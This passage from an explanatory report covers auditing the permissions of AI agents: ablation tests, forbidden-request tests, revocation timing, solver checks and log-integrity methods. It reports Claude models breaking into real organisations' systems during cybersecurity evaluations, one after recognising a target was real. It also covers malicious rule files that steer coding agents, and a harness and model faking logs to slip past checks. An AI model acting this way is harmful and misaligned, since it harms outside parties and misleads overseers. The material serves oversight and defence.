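The order tool may always request the right customer's data in normal use, but a fault or a manipulated request could expose other customers' data. The agent could then send that data out through the open network connection. To find such gaps, the auditor can query each service for a credential's permissions and try harmless connections from inside the agent's environment. The agent's description of its access isn't evidence, because it repeats the prompt.

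Incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show how serious this kind of gap can be. In the tests, Claude models had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target, in environments built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents, covering seven runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

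The models needed only an open connection to get into some of those systems, because the systems were weakly protected. Nobody had given the models credentials for them, so a review that listed only the agents' credentials would have found nothing wrong.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection until a review in July, although the earliest incident dates from January. Two affected organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed the intrusions either, so the lack of complaints was not evidence that the boundary had held.

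Finding the incidents afterwards took far more work than testing the connection would have. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 runs but left out some that also had internet access, including one that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

The false statement in the prompts also made matters worse. None of the prompts defined which systems were in scope, and the models often treated real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic initially saw the incidents mainly as an operational failure, but by September it had concluded that the models also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. One model recognised that a company was real but still attacked it, assuming it was part of the exercise. A correct prompt might therefore have helped, but it might not have prevented every incident.

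Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to keep the model's API keys outside it. Prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.

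The same precautions apply to ordinary deployments. Labels such as "test system", "read-only" and "no internet access" describe what someone intended, so the auditor should test each one using the agent's own access. If the actual limits match the declared ones, the routes the auditor examined are safe for now, but there may be a route nobody thought of, and the next network change could open another.

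### Removing one permission at a time

An agent may have a written reason for a permission and still not need it. The auditor can check by withdrawing the permission and running the task again. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) automates this test for the rule files that tell coding agents how to work in a particular repository. An attacker who can edit such a file can make the agent ask for access unrelated to the user's request.

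In the paper's example, a developer wants to rename a function, but the rule file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server. The test works as follows:

1. A language model translates the rule into separate permissions, here to read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that allows all three.
3. It does the task again three times, each time without one of the permissions. Every run starts from the same copy of the project, and the agent still sees the instruction to upload the archive.
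4. Tests written independently of the rule file check whether the renamed function works.

With n permissions, this takes n + 1 runs. If A(C) is the set of operations that the full configuration allows, and A(C−p) is what remains without permission p, then p is unnecessary for the task when

both runs pass the tests, and A(C−p) ⊊ A(C)

The second condition is that removing a permission must reduce what the agent can access. If the auditor removes permission to read one file but the agent can still read the whole folder, the task will succeed even if it needs that file, so the auditor learns nothing from the result.

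Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files in the test and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds on average and cost $0.22. Every run used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same renaming task. Companies have harder tasks and more varied rule files, so the error rates there could be quite different. A legitimate instruction to publish the software after each change would also look unnecessary in a test that only checks the renamed function.

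If the task succeeds without the permission, the auditor has good evidence that the task doesn't need it. A failure is weaker evidence that the task does need it, because the agent may have made a mistake or run out of time. For example, an agent that normally completes a task 80% of the time will fail one run in five even if the missing permission is irrelevant. Repeating the run makes the result much easier to interpret, because three failures in a row would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

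An agent may be able to do without either of two permissions but not both, for example when each gives it an editing tool. After removing a permission, the auditor should therefore test the next removal on the smaller set, instead of testing each removal on the full set and combining the results. If the task has several minimal sets of permissions, the order of removal determines which one the auditor reaches, so it makes sense to try removing the permissions that carry the company's most important risk first.

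In the shop, the auditor would run these tests on a copy of the systems, so that no customer receives a real refund. The sample of tasks should include rare ones, as it should for a replay like Boundary-Bench's.

### Sending requests that must fail

The tests so far check for permissions the agent doesn't need. The auditor also has to check that the issuer and the enforcement points refuse what the design forbids. *OWASP ASI03*, a glossary entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes several common patterns of privilege abuse. The table lists tests for the shop based on three of them.

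| Pattern | Request that the shop's systems should refuse |
|---|---|
| A powerful agent passes its full access to a helper | A sub-agent that only checks deliveries asks for a refund |
| An agent keeps a credential from an earlier session | The support agent uses yesterday's refund grant on today's order |
| A weaker agent relays instructions to a stronger one | The support agent gives the refund agent an amount and a recipient |

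The auditor should send these requests directly to the issuer or service, without going through the model. Otherwise, the model may not send a request that the service would have accepted, and the test will appear to pass. The auditor should also test each layer separately with the earlier layers switched off, for the reason Noyan gives about backup rules.

The auditor should pair each forbidden request with a permitted one that differs in one detail. For example, the auditor could try to refund €40 on the permitted order and then €40 on another customer's order. If the service refuses both, it may be broken rather than enforcing the permission. The auditor should also check the payment records afterwards, because a service can return an error after the money has left.

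Suppose the auditor sends 300 varied requests that should be refused, and the system refuses all of them. The true rate of wrong acceptances for requests of that kind is probably below about 1%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/300. This applies only if the requests are a fair sample. Even a perfect result doesn't show that the system would refuse every such request, and an attacker will look for one that it accepts.

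Some tests should also involve the agent, particularly by giving it tasks that it can't finish within its permissions. Anthropic warns that agents often look for another way when a task is impossible. It asks its partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution and, before the evaluations begin, to have the model try to leave the sandbox under close human supervision. The partner runs this trial without internet access and tells the model to stop and report if it gets out. A company could run a similar test in a sealed copy of its own systems. If the agent stops and asks for help, that is reassuring about its behaviour but doesn't show whether the enforcement would have held.

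### Measuring expiry and revocation

A lease limits exposure only if services stop accepting the credential when it ends. To measure this, the auditor can make one harmless call per second and note when the service first refuses. A second test revokes the credential halfway through its lease:

revocation delay = time of last accepted call − time of revocation

One measurement of the delay isn't enough, because it would usually understate the worst case. If a service stores the issuer's response for 30 seconds, a single test at a random moment would show a delay of about 15 seconds on average, while the longest delay across 20 such tests would average about 29 seconds.

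The auditor should repeat the test at every service that accepts the credential, and with any refresh or exchanged tokens derived from it. It is also worth making the issuer unavailable for a few minutes, because a service that normally checks each token with the issuer may fall back to accepting every token during an outage. That would make revocation useless when the company may need it.

Leases can work exactly as configured and still be too long. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* gives an example with 100 agents whose tasks take 2 minutes and whose tokens last 15. It calculates 21,666 agent-hours of unnecessary access a day, assuming 1,000 rounds of tasks. That total is unrealistic, because each agent would need 2,000 minutes of work in a day of 1,440. The mismatch between task and token is still a real problem, and a simpler measure captures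 it:

unused share of lease = (length of lease − length of task) ÷ length of lease

Here it is 13/15, or 87%. The auditor can calculate this from recorded tasks and ask why the lease isn't shorter, or why the agent doesn't give it up early.

A good result in a revocation test shows how quickly access ended on the routes tested, under the conditions at the time. It doesn't cover tokens that the issuer has no record of, and revocation could be slower under heavy traffic.

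### Checking every possible request

Tests can cover only some of the requests an agent might make. If the policy consists of precise rules, a solver like the one in Progent can cover all of them. The auditor writes down a property the policy should have, and the solver searches for a counterexample:

is there any request that the policy allows and the ceiling forbids?

If no such request exists, the property holds for every request the rules can describe. If one does, the solver returns it, and the designer can see what to fix. Suppose the shop's rule allows automatic refunds when the amount is at most 50, while the ceiling forbids anything worth more than €50 without approval. Because the rule doesn't specify a currency, the solver could return a refund of 50 pounds, a case that a person writing tests might never have tried.

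This works well for rules that compare amounts, match names or check membership of a list. It becomes difficult or impossible when a policy runs arbitrary code, and it can't prove anything useful about a language model that approves requests by judgement. Some rules are also too vague, such as Zhao's example of a ban on disclosing identifying information, which depends on a message's meaning and not just its recipient or size.

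The solver also uses only the facts in the policy. If the refund rule doesn't record earlier refunds, the solver can't account for them unless the auditor includes them in the property. In Shu's experiments, such omissions let attacks through even though the checks themselves worked.

A proof about a policy file applies to the live system only if the enforcement point uses that file. The auditor should compare the version in use with the version tested, and send a few of the solver's borderline cases to the live system. A change to a tool, a credential or the network can invalidate earlier results even if the policy stays the same, so such changes should trigger new tests without waiting for the next scheduled review.

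## Which records can show that the permissions worked as claimed?

Testing the configuration shows what an agent can do on the day of the test. Companies usually claim more, for example that a person approved every payment last year. To check such a claim, an auditor needs records of what the agent did and must know who wrote them.

### Fixing the claim before opening the logs

Zhao calls a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things in advance:

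- the policy, including its version;
- the actions and the period it covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict.

An auditor can give one of three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is *supported* if every recorded action complied and there is evidence that the records include every action. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

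Zhao applies this to the earlier hypothetical document agent, which summarises and emails the files on one legal matter. The firm that runs it states that "a person approves every external email", which leaves out all four elements. The auditable version is that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, the authorization server must hold a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must have approved that grant before the email was sent.

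The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets one approval cover several documents for the same recipient. A customer who saw only the original statement could be misled on both points, so the firm should publish the full version.

### One month of email

The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm. The table shows what an auditor could conclude from different pieces of evidence.

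| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The configuration alone, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step | Claim undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record emails |
| Email tx-19: all three logs agree on the recipient and file, and a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied |
| Email tx-23: a confirmation in the agent's chat interface and a delivery to a press address, but no grant | Claim contradicted |
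| Email tx-31: no grant in any surviving record, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| A fourth email in the gateway's log that is missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable for this email |

Email tx-23 alone refutes the claim, because the claim covers every email. This finding holds only if the agent sent the email, which its own log confirms, and the grant log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant for it. Short leases make a complete log easier to get. If grants expire after ten minutes, the auditor needs an unbroken log for only the ten minutes before the email, whereas if they last a month, a gap anywhere in that month could leave the auditor unable to tell whether a grant covered the email.

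The confirmation in the chat interface doesn't count as a grant because the agent's own software recorded it, and a fault or an attacker could have produced the entry without anyone clicking. The IETF draft on agent authorisation also treats such a confirmation as insufficient by itself. Despite the verdict, the user may have wanted to send the email, in which case the firm broke its own policy while doing what its employee asked.

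The missing grant for tx-31 could have been recorded in the lost hour of the log. Reporting a violation would treat a lost record as a missing approval, so Zhao recommends reporting the loss as a separate finding. But a dishonest firm then has a reason to lose its logs, since a verdict of "undecidable" looks better than "contradicted". Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. A customer could settle this in a contract, for instance by treating repeated losses as a breach.

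The auditor can't tell who sent the fourth email because a person may use the same email account as the agent. The person could have sent it, or the agent could have sent it without logging it. The auditor could tell if the gateway recorded which program sent each email. This is another reason to give every agent its own identity.

### Why an agent's own log can't support the claim

Zhao proves that some evidence can never justify a "supported" verdict. The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions from their records but never invent any, and that independent systems, such as the gateway, accurately record what passes through them. A rule for reaching verdicts is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

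Suppose an auditor reads only the agent's log:

1. Take any version of March in which the claim is true.
2. Imagine a second version that is identical except that the agent also sent one email without a grant and left it out of its log.
3. The agent's log is the same in both versions.
4. A rule that reads only this log must therefore give the same verdict in both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule has to return "undecidable" in both.

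If the claim was false to begin with, "supported" would be wrong anyway. So a sound rule that uses only the agent's log can never return "supported".

Signing the log doesn't reveal a missing email, because leaving one out changes none of the signed entries. Similarly, if only the agent's team recorded that someone approved an email, the record can't show that the approval happened, because the team could have written the same entry without one.

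Step 3 of the argument fails if someone reads the gateway's log, because the omitted email would appear in the log. This works only if every email has to pass through the gateway. An agent that could log in to a webmail account could send email without using the gateway.

Refuting a claim therefore takes much less evidence than supporting it. An auditor can refute a claim with one email and a complete grant log, but to support it, the auditor needs records that would reveal any violation. Even those records may not be enough, since the proof shows only that they are necessary.

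The records' independence also depends on whom the auditor distrusts. All three logs in the email case come from the same firm. They offer some protection against a faulty agent or its team, but much less against a firm that wants to mislead its auditor. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and hasn't tested the method. The proposed test would involve planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reached the right verdict.

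### Comparing the agent's log with an outside record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outside record would expose false logs in practice. They studied the *harness*, the program that hosts the model and usually writes the log.

The researchers gave one harness, the coding agent aider, a *hash chain*, a log in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one. Anyone who later edits an entry breaks the chain. They then made aider write false records as it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. A separate log outside aider's control exposed the false records in all 28 runs. The hash chain exposed none of them, because nobody had changed the entries after aider wrote them.

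The outside log records the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that run, and the files that change. Software compares it with the harness's log to find events missing from the harness's log and entries there that have no match in the outside log, which were invented or changed.

The 28 runs were the easiest test, because the researchers knew which records were false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before creating any records. The comparison then found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On a different set of records in five formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions the researchers had specified beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms had the same harmless cause, and further exceptions reduced the number to 1. A company should therefore expect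 to adjust the comparison for its own logs before relying on it.

Reading the harness's log carefully worked much less well. The researchers asked three language models and a panel of people to identify altered logs.

| Reader | Altered logs identified | Unaltered logs wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
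| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

The alterations were deliberately subtle, so readers would probably notice cruder ones more often. The logs were still useful for understanding the work, and the models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs. But a model that explains a log well may not notice that part of it is false.

Logs can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, requests a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from its logs in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, but an auditor checking whether an agent tried to exceed its permissions would miss them. Such gaps were uncommon in other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered logs,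 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

Dai and colleagues also examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

An outside log has weaknesses too. The researchers built a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log of model traffic, so both received the false result. The log of programs still had the test's real exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. A model that knew the comparison rules got 35 of 100 fabrications past the original check, all by reusing genuine sentences. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second half of that test.

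Whoever operates the outside log could also rewrite it. The researchers therefore compared it with the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. Their test tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method may be harder to run on agents that work for days.

### Which records to compare for a permission

An outside log of this kind shows what the agent did, but the auditor also needs the issuer's log to see whether the agent had permission. A just-in-time system already has an issuer that can log grants and a service or gateway that can log actions. If the team running the agent can't edit either log, the company has most of the independent evidence it needs. The logs must share an identifier and record details such as the recipient or amount.

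| Claim | Evidence to compare |
|---|---|
| Every refund had a grant for that order and amount | The issuer's grants and the payment system's refunds |
| The payment system accepted no refund after its grant expired | The issuer's expiry times and the payment system's refund times |
| Staff approved every refund above €50 | The issuer's record of approvals and the payment system's refunds |
| The agent never exported the customer list | The customer database's own log of queries |
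| The agent couldn't have exported the customer list | Tests of the configuration, since records show only what happened |

### What a clean sample establishes

Software can match every refund with a grant. Other questions need a person's judgement, such as whether a customer's photograph really showed a damaged item, and an auditor may have time to check only a sample. If the auditor draws 300 refunds at random and finds nothing wrong, the true exception rate is probably below about 1%, as with the 300 refused requests in the enforcement tests. For a clean sample of n, the exact 95% upper limit p comes from

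(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The shop makes 60 refunds a day, or 21,900 a year, so about 220 of them could be unjustified even if a sample of 300 contained none. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000, also with none. One exception among the 300 would contradict a claim about every refund and raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

A clean sample therefore can't support the claim that every refund was justified. The shop could make the weaker claim, at a stated level of confidence, that fewer than 1% of its recorded refunds were unjustified.

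The limit applies only to the list the auditor sampled. If the agent's log omits 50 refunds, the auditor can't select them from that log, however large the sample. The auditor should also draw refunds from the payment system and look for them in the agent's log, which tests whether the log is complete. Checking refunds from the agent's log against the payment system tests whether the recorded refunds happened.

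The sample also has to be random, because a single outage could cause many violations, and an auditor who picked a quiet week for convenience would miss them all.

### An audited deployment in consumer finance

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identities of applicants for a credit product in the United States. The earlier, partly manual process handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers.

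An access review found that the agents' service accounts had permissions that no role justified. The company's identity system assigned access according to employees' jobs and couldn't limit a credential to one agent's task, so the agents received broad production accounts. This was a control failure whether or not anyone had misused a tool, because the agents could do more than a case required.

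The fix was to check each call at the layer through which the agents reach their tools. An agent may use only the tools and operations listed for its workflow and role. This restriction doesn't by itself make the access temporary.

The tool logs were good enough for debugging, but their entries didn't include the case number, so an auditor who started with a rejected applicant couldn't reliably find the document and policy checks behind that decision. This matters because US law requires a lender that turns someone down to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered.

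Guda and colleagues required every tool call to include the case number, so that internal auditors could reconstruct all the tool calls for any case from its number alone. The team had to modify and retest every existing tool, which is a good reason to add such an identifier when first building a tool.

Internal audit also found a fault that the system's monitoring had missed. The compliance team had removed an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but no one had yet approved the new policy for the agents' use, so they kept running the check on applicants who no longer needed it. Their actions matched the old policy, so an auditor who compared the logs only with that version would have found nothing wrong. An auditable claim therefore has to name the policy version. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person while a newer version awaits approval.

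They also prove that their audit check passes a case exactly when the case meets five conditions, including permitted tools and a current policy. The proof assumes that every tool call goes through the checking layer. The system numbers the events in each case, so deleting one leaves a gap, but a call that bypasses the layer is never numbered and leaves no gap. An auditor could look for such calls in records kept by others, such as a credit bureau's list of the requests it received.

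The company's audit records are confidential, so outsiders can't check the paper's account of the deployment. The paper's claims are therefore not auditable to them under Zhao's definition.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some companies will soon be legally required to keep such logs. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system once it is in use. Companies that use such a system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*).

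The human oversight rules, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

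European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the dates from which these duties apply:

| Kind of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and assessing creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products under the laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out. Most systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that regularly gets new tools could lose this exemption quickly, depending on how regulators interpret "significant". Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

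Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that assesses loan applicants would normally qualify, while the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't.

Article 12 doesn't require that anyone outside the harness write the logs. Apart from a short list for remote biometric identification, it also doesn't specify which details to record. A company could therefore keep the logs the law requires and still be unable to show that its agents stayed within their permissions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for compliance in high-risk work that people and AI share. Such logs can miss failures in how people delegate and oversee work.

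Oversight under Article 14 is even harder to show from a log of approvals. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command, and each approval would have looked like human oversight in the log. A company would have better evidence if it also recorded what each approver saw and how often approvers caught planted errors.
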